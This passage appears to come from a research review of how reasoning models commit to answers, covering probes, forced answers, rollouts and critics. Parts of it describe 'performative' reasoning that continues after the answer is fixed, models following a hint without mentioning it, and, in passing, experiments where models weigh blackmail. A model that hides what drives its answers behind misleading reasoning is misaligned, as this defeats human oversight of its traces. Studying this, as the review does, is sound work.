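Training sets the weights w and W, so the probe learns which recent sentences to draw on. It then combines c with the current sentence's hidden state to choose among no guess, mid-guess and final guess. The labels came from forced answers on MATH-500. A probe "fires" when it predicts a final guess for two sentences in a row, and these were the results on other MATH-500 problems:

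| Model | Fires too early | Never fires | Fires at the exact sentence | Median delay, as a share of the trace | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 48% |

The probes usually fire after the boundary, often long after it. The paper reports a 98% detection rate for Qwen3-14B and describes detection as firing within two sentences, which is hard to reconcile with a median delay of 19% of the trace. The rate probably counts any firing that isn't early. For gemma, an appendix reports no misses at the best settings, which doesn't match the 25% miss rate in the main results.

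According to the abstract, stopping at the boundary can shorten traces by up to 55% with negligible impact on performance, but the maximum given in the conclusion is 35%. The detailed accuracy figures are for gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, stopping at the first predicted final guess saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full trace's accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, the method saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Using the probe still worked better than stopping every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, so the probe does detect something about individual traces, though it may be only the word that the model is about to write.

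### Preference over a fixed set of answers

Zhang and colleagues instead measure when the model's preference stops changing. In their main task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct has to say whether the sum of four numbers is even, in a five-line reply that ends with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, they calculate how probable each answer would be as the next piece of text. The score S of an answer is the log of its total probability over a list of accepted wordings, and the preference is

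δ = S(yes) − S(no)

If these are the only two answers, the probability of "yes" is σ(δ), where σ is the same function as in the probe formula. A δ of 2 corresponds to 88%. The commitment time is the earliest token at which the preferred answer matches the final one, |δ| is at least 2, and the preferred answer doesn't flip again before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the verdict.

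| Version of the task | Traces | Verdict appears at token | Mean lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum of four numbers even? | 96 | 43 | 17 |
| Same, with different prompt wording | 96 | 54 | 20 |
| Same, with "affirmative" and "negative" | 96 | 41 | 17 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 64 | 37 | 31 |

In the comparison task, the preference settled after about six tokens on average, probably before the model had written either sum. The model was 84% accurate on this task, compared with 100% on the other versions. Its preference also settled on wrong answers, with a mean lead of about 19 tokens in eight traces. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

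Part of the lead is almost automatic, because once the model has written "Verdict:", the next word is usually close to certain. In a five-line reply whose verdict comes at token 43, a lead of 17 tokens is about two lines of a fixed template. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter format that made every verdict easy to detect, the lead shrank but stayed positive.

The definition also works only in hindsight, since it requires knowing that the preference won't flip later. Simple rules for spotting commitment as it happens tended to stop too early, though rules calibrated on similar traces did better. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the hidden states toward the other answer, δ moved slightly, but the preference rarely reversed and what the model wrote didn't reliably change. They don't claim that the settled preference controls the answer, or that the text after it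 is irrelevant.

### Answers from partial traces

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut reasoning traces at every tenth of their length. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and the 12,032 of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. After each cut, they had the model produce one token and recorded the probability of each answer letter.

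Without reasoning, accuracy on GPQA Diamond ranged from 31% to 42% across the models. With the full trace, it ranged from 49% to 73%, and the steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. The probability of the final answer generally rose as the trace went on. But the models got 7–11% of questions right without reasoning and wrong with the full trace, compared with 4–5% on MMLU-Pro. Confidence rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so high confidence is a poor sign that a model can stop reasoning.

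The gains come mostly from the content of the trace. Across both tests, the models' own traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random tokens of the same length changed it by −4 to +4 points, and traces from other questions changed it by −18 to +3. The original tokens in random order still raised accuracy by as much as 11 points, perhaps because words from the right answer are common in them.

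Another experiment by Ballon and colleagues shows that an answer can be available without being fixed. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. Given the first 20% of a trace on GPQA Diamond, the second model was right 21–34% of the time when it had to answer at once and 43–68% when it could keep reasoning. Given the first 80%, those figures fell to 16–25% and 26–50%. Longer wrong traces were harder to recover from, but further reasoning still helped. Since the second model didn't write the trace, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would recover from its own wrong reasoning.

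### One pivotal step or many small ones

Scalena and colleagues find that a single sentence usually takes the model to its final answer. Du and colleagues report a different pattern for Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode when its final answer is wrong. They estimate the probability of that wrong answer from rollouts and call it "high" when at least 32 of 50 rollouts give that answer, which is enough to conclude with confidence that the probability exceeds one half. If the probability is not high at the start of a trace but is high at the end, they call the climb sudden when a single step covers at least half of the distance between the trace's lowest and highest probabilities, and gradual otherwise.

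By this rule, 59% of the thinking model's wrong answers came from gradual climbs and 24% from sudden ones. Another 12% were high from the first step. With thinking turned off, models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters reached 48–56% of their wrong answers suddenly and 39–46% gradually.

A probability that rises from 0.1 to 1 in three separate jumps of 0.3 still counts as "gradual", because no single jump covers half the distance. Thinking traces contain hundreds of steps, while traces without thinking contain dozens or a little over a hundred. The probability has more steps over which to rise in a longer trace, so some of the difference may come from length.

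Macar and colleagues give a third picture in *Thought Branches*, which follows a hint's influence through a trace. They asked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The hint always favoured a wrong answer. They studied 40 of the questions where it raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they hand-picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

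They then copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and Macar and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as having "no single pivot point". The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests the hint makes the model less likely to reconsider.

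This is compatible with the finding by Du and colleagues that a hint leaves few consequential steps, and sometimes a probability near 1 from the beginning, because the two studies measured different things. Du and colleagues measured how predictable the outcome is while the hint is in the prompt, where it can settle the outcome before the reasoning starts. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so only the copied text could carry its influence, and they measured how that influence built up sentence by sentence.

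Differences in task, model and definition could all contribute to the wider disagreement:

| | Scalena and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Macar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics, logic, science | Mathematics | Multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint |
| Model | Three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters | Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
| Answers studied | The model's own, right or wrong | Wrong ones | The hinted wrong ones |
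| Test | Forced answer after each sentence | Rollouts after each step | Rollouts after copying text to a hint-free prompt |
| Main pattern | One large jump | More gradual climbs than sudden ones | Gradual increase |

The definition probably explains much of the gap between Scalena et al. and Du et al. A forced answer changes abruptly when a calculation produces the number that the question asks for. In the multiplication, confidence in 29,842 would jump at the second or third line, while the share of correct rollouts would stay near 99% throughout, so only the forced-answer test would show a sharp boundary. The two tests also disagreed about the 66666 trace.

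The task also matters. *Thought Anchors* and the hint experiment both use rollouts from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, yet the 66666 trace has a large jump and most of the hinted traces don't. This may be because a mathematical answer can depend on one good choice of method, while the argument for a multiple-choice answer, which is visible from the start, can build gradually. But this compares only one well-studied trace with 40 others, and the copying may also have made the jumps smaller. Macar and colleagues found, in experiments on models deciding whether to blackmail someone, that sentences taken from another context usually had smaller effects than ones the model wrote in place.

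The effect of the model is harder to isolate. Scalena and colleagues find large differences between model families in where the boundary falls, and Du and colleagues find more gradual climbs with thinking on than off. But neither comparison explains why the two studies disagree, because the studies share no model or test. Running forced answers and rollouts on the same traces, with one rule for what counts as sudden, would separate the effect of the definition from the effects of the other two causes.

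The smooth curves in Ballon and colleagues' results are averages over many questions, so they can't show whether the answer becomes fixed gradually or suddenly in a single trace. If ten traces each jump from 0 to 1 at a different place, their average rises by 0.1 at each place.

### What stopping a trace can distort

Forced answering assumes that inserting the end-of-reasoning marker makes the model stop reasoning and answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that it often doesn't. They tested four reasoning models with two methods of early stopping. One method tries out an answer when the model writes "Wait" and stops if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. The other asks for answers at regular intervals and stops when they agree. Some models continued reasoning after the inserted marker and later wrote the marker themselves.

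Averaged over five sets of questions, this happened in 16% or 28% of cases for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, depending on the stopping method, and in 34% or 23% for QwQ-32B. For Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rates were below 3%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, it never happened when the model ended its reasoning by itself. It was rare when early stopping removed less than a fifth of the trace, but happened in about 40% of cases when early stopping removed more than nine-tenths.

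The text before the second marker looks like the reasoning the model would have done if it had not been stopped early. It contains nearly all the occurrences of "Wait", and it is longer when early stopping has cut more. With one method, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker and 463 after it on AIME problems. The tokens that a method appears to save may therefore reappear in the answer.

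Koh and colleagues suspected that the models' attention to the inserted marker was too weak, so they added a constant to its attention scores while the model was answering. This reduced the extra reasoning. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had kept reasoning after the marker, accuracy fell from 92% to 80%, but it rose on the other problems, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. For some of the 99, the model probably still needed the reasoning that the stopping method had treated as unnecessary.

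Scalena and colleagues add the opening words of an answer after the marker, and Ballon and colleagues allow only one token, so the model can't continue its visible reasoning in either case. But Koh and colleagues' results suggest that a model interrupted this way may not have fully switched to answering, and its forced answer might then differ from the one it would have given after finishing normally.

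The format can distort a forced answer even at the end of the trace. Qwen3-8B was less accurate when Ballon and colleagues gave it the whole trace than when they gave it 90%. This happened because 27% of its traces contained a box for the final answer, which made the model more likely to choose "A". Because they define the eventual answer as the forced answer after the full trace, this error also affects their measure of how soon the model commits to an answer.

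A forced answer may also repeat an answer that the trace has already stated. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to grade-school problems. Most of these solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Introducing errors into the last third of the solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. After Garcia deleted only the line with the answer, similar errors lowered it by only 4 points. In another test, the reasoning was correct but the last line gave a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed that line in 63–100% of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in about 1%.

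These models were reading solutions they hadn't written, and most weren't reasoning models. When Garcia tested models during generation, fewer than 5% of answers were fixed early. A strong influence from the last stated answer therefore doesn't imply that the model chose the answer before reasoning.

Another explanation for the commitment boundary is that it may sometimes be the sentence that first states the answer, after which confidence stays high because the model can copy the answer. Some of the numbers altered after the boundary would then be restatements of the answer, which could explain some of the 28% of answers that changed. The models in that study have at least 14 billion parameters, and Garcia found that the effect weakens in that range, so copying may explain only some cases. Scalena and colleagues could test this by removing every statement of the answer from a trace before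 forcing the model to answer. If the boundary stayed in the same place, the model would have to be getting the answer from the rest of the reasoning.

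## Whether a readable answer is a decision already made

Forced answering interrupts the model, and the interruption can distort the answer. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the hidden states of a trace that the model wrote undisturbed. If a probe can name the final answer long before the text does, it is tempting to conclude that the model had already decided. That conclusion depends on three premises:

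1. At some point in the trace, a probe can read the final answer from the hidden states.
2. What it reads is the final answer, and not something that happens to coincide with it.
3. The model uses that information to produce its answer.

### Answers that probes can read early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two models much larger than those in most work in this field, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Both answered four-option questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. For each layer, the researchers trained an attention probe to predict the model's final choice from the hidden states up to a given point. They compared the probes with forced answers and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A".

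On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and Gemini caught up later. The probe for R1 beat chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues report the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and Gemini's accuracy curves, where zero means that the two improve at the same rate. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two datasets differed less for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

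One MMLU-Redux question asks what "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident in option B before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

The comparison with Gemini probably makes the text seem less revealing than it is. Gemini had instructions not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Someone who knew what "New World Order" meant could have predicted R1's answer from the question alone, without access to its hidden states.

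Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much later answers on tasks that need calculation. Their probe takes the hidden state h of a single token and computes

P = softmax(GeLU(hA) B L)

A and B are trained matrices that pass the hidden state through a bottleneck of 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and L is the model's own output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained on their twelve tasks.

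In the Parity task, which is to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, the model counts through the sequence in its trace. For the trained model, the probe's probability for the answer was 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, no better than guessing, and 0.97 after the last. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94. In another task, which is to determine whether two points in a graph are connected, the answer became readable only once the trace contained a complete path or cycle.

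Xu and colleagues also found an early signal on MMLU and a set of commonsense questions. The two studies therefore agree that answers are readable early when the model can recall them and late when it has to work them out. They differ on what the early signal is. Xu and colleagues consider it a coarse "gist", because on almost all tasks the early probe was right less often than the model was when it answered without reasoning.

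That comparison may reflect the probe more than the signal. A model that answers directly can draw on every token of the question, but this probe gets one hidden state. Boppana and colleagues found that a linear probe on single tokens was 31.9% accurate on R1's MMLU-Redux traces, compared with 88.0% for their attention probe. They conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer in readable form at every token. Their attention probe can therefore show that the answer is somewhere in the hidden states so far, but not that it is in the latest one.

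### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Training a probe on random or shuffled labels checks whether its score could come from something other than the hidden states. When Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probe on random answers, its accuracy fell to 28.2%, about chance. This makes it unlikely that a flaw in the evaluation produced the probe's 88.0% accuracy.

They also take it as evidence that the probe wasn't solving the questions itself, but this is less convincing. Random labels on new questions can't be predicted, so even a probe that could solve every question would score at chance.

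Training a probe on shuffled labels can show that chance accuracy is higher than expected. Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which option R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would mention next, excluding the final answer. They expected guessing to succeed a third of the time, but a probe trained on shuffled labels was right 42.6% of the time. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely to come next than others.

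A control task is a harder test of the probe because it uses arbitrary labels that the probe can learn only by memorizing, so success shows how much the probe can do by itself. Han and colleagues credit the idea to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and ran a related check on a synthetic task. They trained four probes of increasing size, up to 6.3 million parameters, to read the final answer before the model had started reasoning. Accuracy on the training examples rose with size from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, close to the 0.176 expected from guessing, which shows that the larger probes had only memorized more.

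A probe can also miss information that is there. A quarter of the way through R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on MMLU-Redux, a probe given only the last 64 tokens predicted the final answer 29.4% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common letter (26.7%). On the same model and benchmark, the full-trace probe from *Reasoning Theater* averaged 64.5% over all positions. These figures cover different parts of the trace, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that how early a probe can read the answer depends partly on how much of the trace it is given.

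### Solutions in failed reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for solutions using activation patching instead of a trained probe. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve the GSM8K problems twice, once with written reasoning and once giving only an answer. They then copied the hidden state of one token from the first run into the last position of the second run's prompt and let the model continue.

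| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct with only an answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch leads to the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's written reasoning failed on about 200 problems, and for all but six, at least one patch led to the correct answer. But the researchers tried a patch at every token of the trace in about half of the layers. For a 150-token trace in a 32-layer model, that is about 2,400 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

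The share of patches that succeed is more informative, and it was higher when the written reasoning had been correct. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% still produced the correct answer, so the content of the hidden state also matters.

Even so, the patches don't necessarily contain the answer. Patches from the first quarter of the trace succeeded most often, at 34% for Llama and 36% for Qwen, and those from the last quarter least often, at 22% and 23%. Patches from verbs succeeded 42% and 47% of the time, while those from the results of calculations succeeded 19% and 12% of the time. If the patches contained the answer, those from tokens near the end of the trace, especially tokens that state results, should have worked best.

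Patches from words such as verbs also led the model to write out correct reasoning more often. A likely explanation is that many successful patches switch the model from answering directly to working step by step, and it solves the problem only after the patch. If so, the hidden states contain something that helps the model find the answer, which is weaker than what the first premise requires.

### Final answer or next word

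A probe can predict its target by using something that is only correlated with it. Xu and colleagues found a simple case when they tried to predict the length of a trace from its first hidden states. The predictions were good on Parity, where the trace counts through a sequence in the input and so gets longer as the sequence does. The probe could therefore succeed by using the length of the input, even if the model hadn't planned its reasoning in advance. On the graph task, where the trace's length depends on the path between the two points, the predictions were unreliable.

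For answers, the word the model is about to write can cause the same problem. Han and colleagues tested this with DecisionDepth, a synthetic task in which the model chooses among several named candidates. They used correct responses from Qwen3.5-4B, which reasoned in its visible reply with thinking mode off. A probe trying to read the answer had an accuracy of 0.182, about chance, sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it. Accuracy rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after.

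To separate the two signals, they developed emission-controlled dual-target probing. They chose the position just before a wrong candidate first appears in a trace, if the right one hasn't appeared yet. At these positions, they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the next candidate mentioned, M, and the other to predict the final answer, F. M is always a wrong candidate, so M and F always differ.

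Each target needs its own baseline, or null. With K candidates, a random guess at F is right 1/K of the time. M is easier to guess, because a probe that had learned only to rule out the final answer would be right 1/(K − 1) of the time. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its baseline:

Δ = [Acc(M) − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [Acc(F) − mean of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, this is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The table includes a second model and a public set of logic puzzles, with baselines in brackets:

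| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The result for the logic puzzles is weaker, because only 61 traces met the condition that the right answer hadn't yet appeared. Han and colleagues had set a minimum of 150, so they used a broader set that includes later positions.

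They also checked whether their probe could have found the final answer if the hidden states had contained it. They added an artificial signal for the answer to Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states on DecisionDepth. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy for the final answer from 0.221 to 0.317. The probe can therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, though the model might encode its answer differently.

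These results show that a hidden state can strongly represent a candidate that the model will reject, and that a probe's high accuracy just before the model states its answer may come from the word about to be written. They don't show that probes which succeed much earlier have the same problem. DecisionDepth requires several steps, and as with Parity, there may be no final answer to read until those steps are done. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the word about to be written explains the success of other final-answer probes.

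The problem is especially relevant to the logit lens, which requires no training and passes a model's hidden states directly through its output layer, the layer that predicts the next token. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer in nine models, and counted a model as committed when that probability was above 0.3. In one of their examples, the model derives a minimum of 16 from a standard inequality while the probability stays at 0.00. At the next step, it writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability is 1.00. Li and colleagues concede that in mathematical derivations the method may detect commitment to a token rather than knowledge of the solution.

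### Where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also found a case where the final answer is the stronger signal. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU in thinking mode and used a full-trace attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They tested every position where the next option mentioned within 64 tokens differed from the final answer. At layer 22, accuracy exceeded the baseline by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next mention.

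The probe for the final answer can't have succeeded by detecting which option the trace would mention next, because that option differed from the final answer at every position. It also worked before the trace had mentioned any option, exceeding its baseline by 0.402. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. This is evidence that the probe doesn't solve the questions itself, since it would then predict the correct answer more often.

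This is the best support for the second premise, with two qualifications. The final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure how much the model stores about each. This was also the third attempt at the experiment, after validity checks ruled out the first two, which used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The model, the task, the positions and the probe all differ between this experiment and the one on DecisionDepth. Han and colleagues tried to find out which of them matters by running two models on both tasks with the same method:

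| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No result, because only 2 of 12 next-mention probes improved in training | Final answer stronger, but exploratory |
| Qwen3-8B | No result, because one next-mention probe at each layer got worse in training | Final answer stronger (the result above) |

Because there is no usable result on DecisionDepth, the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from other possible causes. The result for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU is exploratory because the researchers wrote a new protocol for it after its probes failed a preliminary training check. If the result holds, the model can't be the whole explanation, since the next mention was the stronger signal for Qwen3.5-4B in the original experiment. The task is a plausible cause because MMLU depends more on recall, but the probe and the choice of positions could also be causes.

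### Whether the model uses the answer

Forced answers give some support to the third premise. When forced to answer MMLU-Redux questions at the start of its reasoning, R1 usually gave the same answer as it did after the full trace, so it could already use the information at that point. This doesn't establish that R1 uses the same information when it answers after a full trace.

Boppana and colleagues also stopped traces once the probe was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. This shows that the probe predicts well, but they scored the probe's answer, not the model's, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have used that answer.

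Li and colleagues intervened directly with a method called direction ablation. They changed the hidden state h at the last token position to

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

where d is the direction, with length 1, that the output layer associates with the answer's token. They then let the model write a new response and counted how often it changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 20 questions per benchmark:

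| Depth of the altered layer | MATH-500 | ProsQA (graph planning) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 86% | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| 97% | 10% | 30% | 5% |

The 55% is the largest of 48 results, one for each combination of four models, three benchmarks and four layers. It represents 11 of 20 questions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74%, without correcting for the choice of the largest result. The four models' average rates across benchmarks and layers ranged from 8% to 19%.

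Each result also comes from the most effective of four strengths, α = 1, 3, 5 or 10. Only α = 1 removes the component along the answer's direction, d. The remaining component is (1 − α)(h · d), so at α = 10 it is nine times its original size and reversed. This pushes the model strongly against writing the word, which is a different test from removing information.

Some of the printed outputs suggest that this pressure damaged the model's writing. At α = 5, one ProsQA response began normally, then repeated a fragment of the answer. At α = 10, another consisted of such fragments, and a third had intact sentences but wrote "impu" for "impus". The unaltered model answered 98.3% of ProsQA questions correctly, so almost any damage to the output would count as a change in correctness. The model may still have reached its answer in such cases and only failed to write it properly.

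Li and colleagues point to one case in which ablation turned a wrong answer into a right one, which damage alone wouldn't easily explain. But they describe no control that alters a random direction by the same amount, so the results can't show how much of the effect is specific to the answer. The new responses also seem to start from the question, since the first of the three opens with "Let's break down the problem step by step". The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an answer that was readable partway through a trace determined the final answer.

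ProsQA also shows why that test would be useful. In one trace from the 32-billion-parameter model, the logit lens put the correct answer above 0.8 from the first step, and the trace continued for more than 30 steps. Yet the models tested scored over 94% on ProsQA with written reasoning and near zero without it. The first step may have been all the reasoning the model needed, or the direct answers may have failed for another reason, such as their format. If neither is true, the answer was readable at a point where the model couldn't use it.

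Li and colleagues also cut each trace at a step where the model already seemed committed, then had it answer. Its accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. They conclude that much of the later text isn't needed. But they chose the qualifying step at which the model gave the correct answer the highest probability, so some of the advantage comes from that selection. On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the difference from nearby steps was close to zero.

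Han and colleagues tested how the same intervention affects which candidate a model mentions next and its final answer. On DecisionDepth, they replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's mention with the state just before another's in the same trace. The model mentioned the other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention.

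In this experiment, the readable candidate controlled the next mention but had almost no visible effect on the final answer. The effect on the next mention is close to expected, because the state just before a word has to contain what the later layers need to write it. Han and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Their planned experiment steered hidden states toward a chosen candidate, but it had failed its own check, changing none of 400 answers at the place where the model states its answer.

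### Answers that the model later abandons

A model may have an answer and be able to use it, but still change it later. Boppana and colleagues show a trace in which R1 has to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's top prediction was option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1's text brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. All three premises could have been true of option B when the probe was at 90%, even though R1 had not yet decided. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that nothing later in the trace would change the answer.

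The strongest candidates for early decisions are the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. R1 expressed doubt less often in these traces, with 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This supports the view that the probe measures something real about the model's uncertainty. But such traces can be identified only after they end, because the probe's reading may not show that R1 is about to change its answer, as at step 37 of the Python trace.

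## Whether the step that reads as decisive is the one that mattered

Most people who study a trace have only its text, and they pick out the steps that look important. A step's judged importance is how important it looks to a reader, human or model, from the text alone. Its measured importance is estimated from rollouts, for example as its advantage or its counterfactual importance.

The step that reads as decisive can have little effect on the answer. When Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, reasoning traces that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a "no" 99% of the time. But the sentence itself had almost no measured effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.

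Steps that look alike can also have very different effects. In the geometry trace from Du and colleagues, one of the two self-checking steps begins "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and had no effect. The other reads "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Point A did have a sign error.

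A step's measured importance depends on what the model would probably have written without it, but a trace contains only what the model did write. A reader therefore has to guess how likely the outcome already was and how much the step changed that likelihood. In the geometry trace, the reader would have to know that point A is wrong and that the model would often have missed the error without the step.

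### How well people pick out influential steps

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 university graduates 50 multiple-choice questions about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. For each question, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would make the model write something different in place of a marked target sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. The researchers had found the answers by deleting sentences one at a time and having the model rewrite the target at a temperature of zero.

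Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

This is weaker evidence about decisive steps than it may seem. In one question, the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that sentence was deleted, the model began its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". A participant who chose the sentence that gives the sprint's length would have been wrong, although it is reasonable to think the fact came from there. The traces also came from grade-school problems that the models always solved, so many of these deletions may have changed a step's wording without affecting the answer.

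Participants were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. A score below chance suggests they had a consistent idea of importance that differed from what deletion measures.

### Judges and trained critics

Du and colleagues tested more directly whether a reader can find the steps that change the outcome. They used traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, along with their rollout-based labels for consequential steps. The judges were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B, all with thinking mode on.

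Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step to rate. With one prompt, the judge rated the step's advantage directly, from −1 to 1, after a reminder that most steps change little. With another, the judge estimated how likely the model was to reach its final answer after the step, and the researchers took the difference between the estimates for neighbouring steps.

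To score a judge, they ranked all the steps by the importance it predicted and worked down the list. Precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, is roughly the average precision. A random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence baseline, the share of all steps that are consequential, which is about 0.02 here.

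Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels contain sampling error from the limited number of rollouts. Du and colleagues estimated the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, at about 0.6 by ranking steps with half of the rollouts and comparing that ranking with labels from the other half.

Judges that estimated probabilities scored 0.018–0.027 whatever their size, no better than chance. Judges asked for the advantage directly did better, and their scores rose with size from 0.021 to 0.065. In a separate test on problems from the AMC 23 competition, scores rose from 0.027 to 0.080. Larger judges do get some information from the text, but on the main test the best one reached only about a ninth of the ceiling.

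The researchers then fine-tuned the same four models on rollout data, which produced what they call critics. A critic estimates the probability of the final answer after each step, and the differences between its estimates give the advantages. The critics trained on 80% of the data from five sets of mathematics problems. These are their results on the remaining 20% and on AMC 23:

| | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
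|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC, both test sets | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, held-out data | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, AMC 23 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.18–0.29 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56 |

If a critic ranked 1,000 steps from incorrect responses, about three of its top five would be consequential. For correct responses on the held-out data, usually fewer than one of the top five would be. Even for incorrect responses, precision fell to about half the ceiling when Du and colleagues looked at the top 2% of steps.

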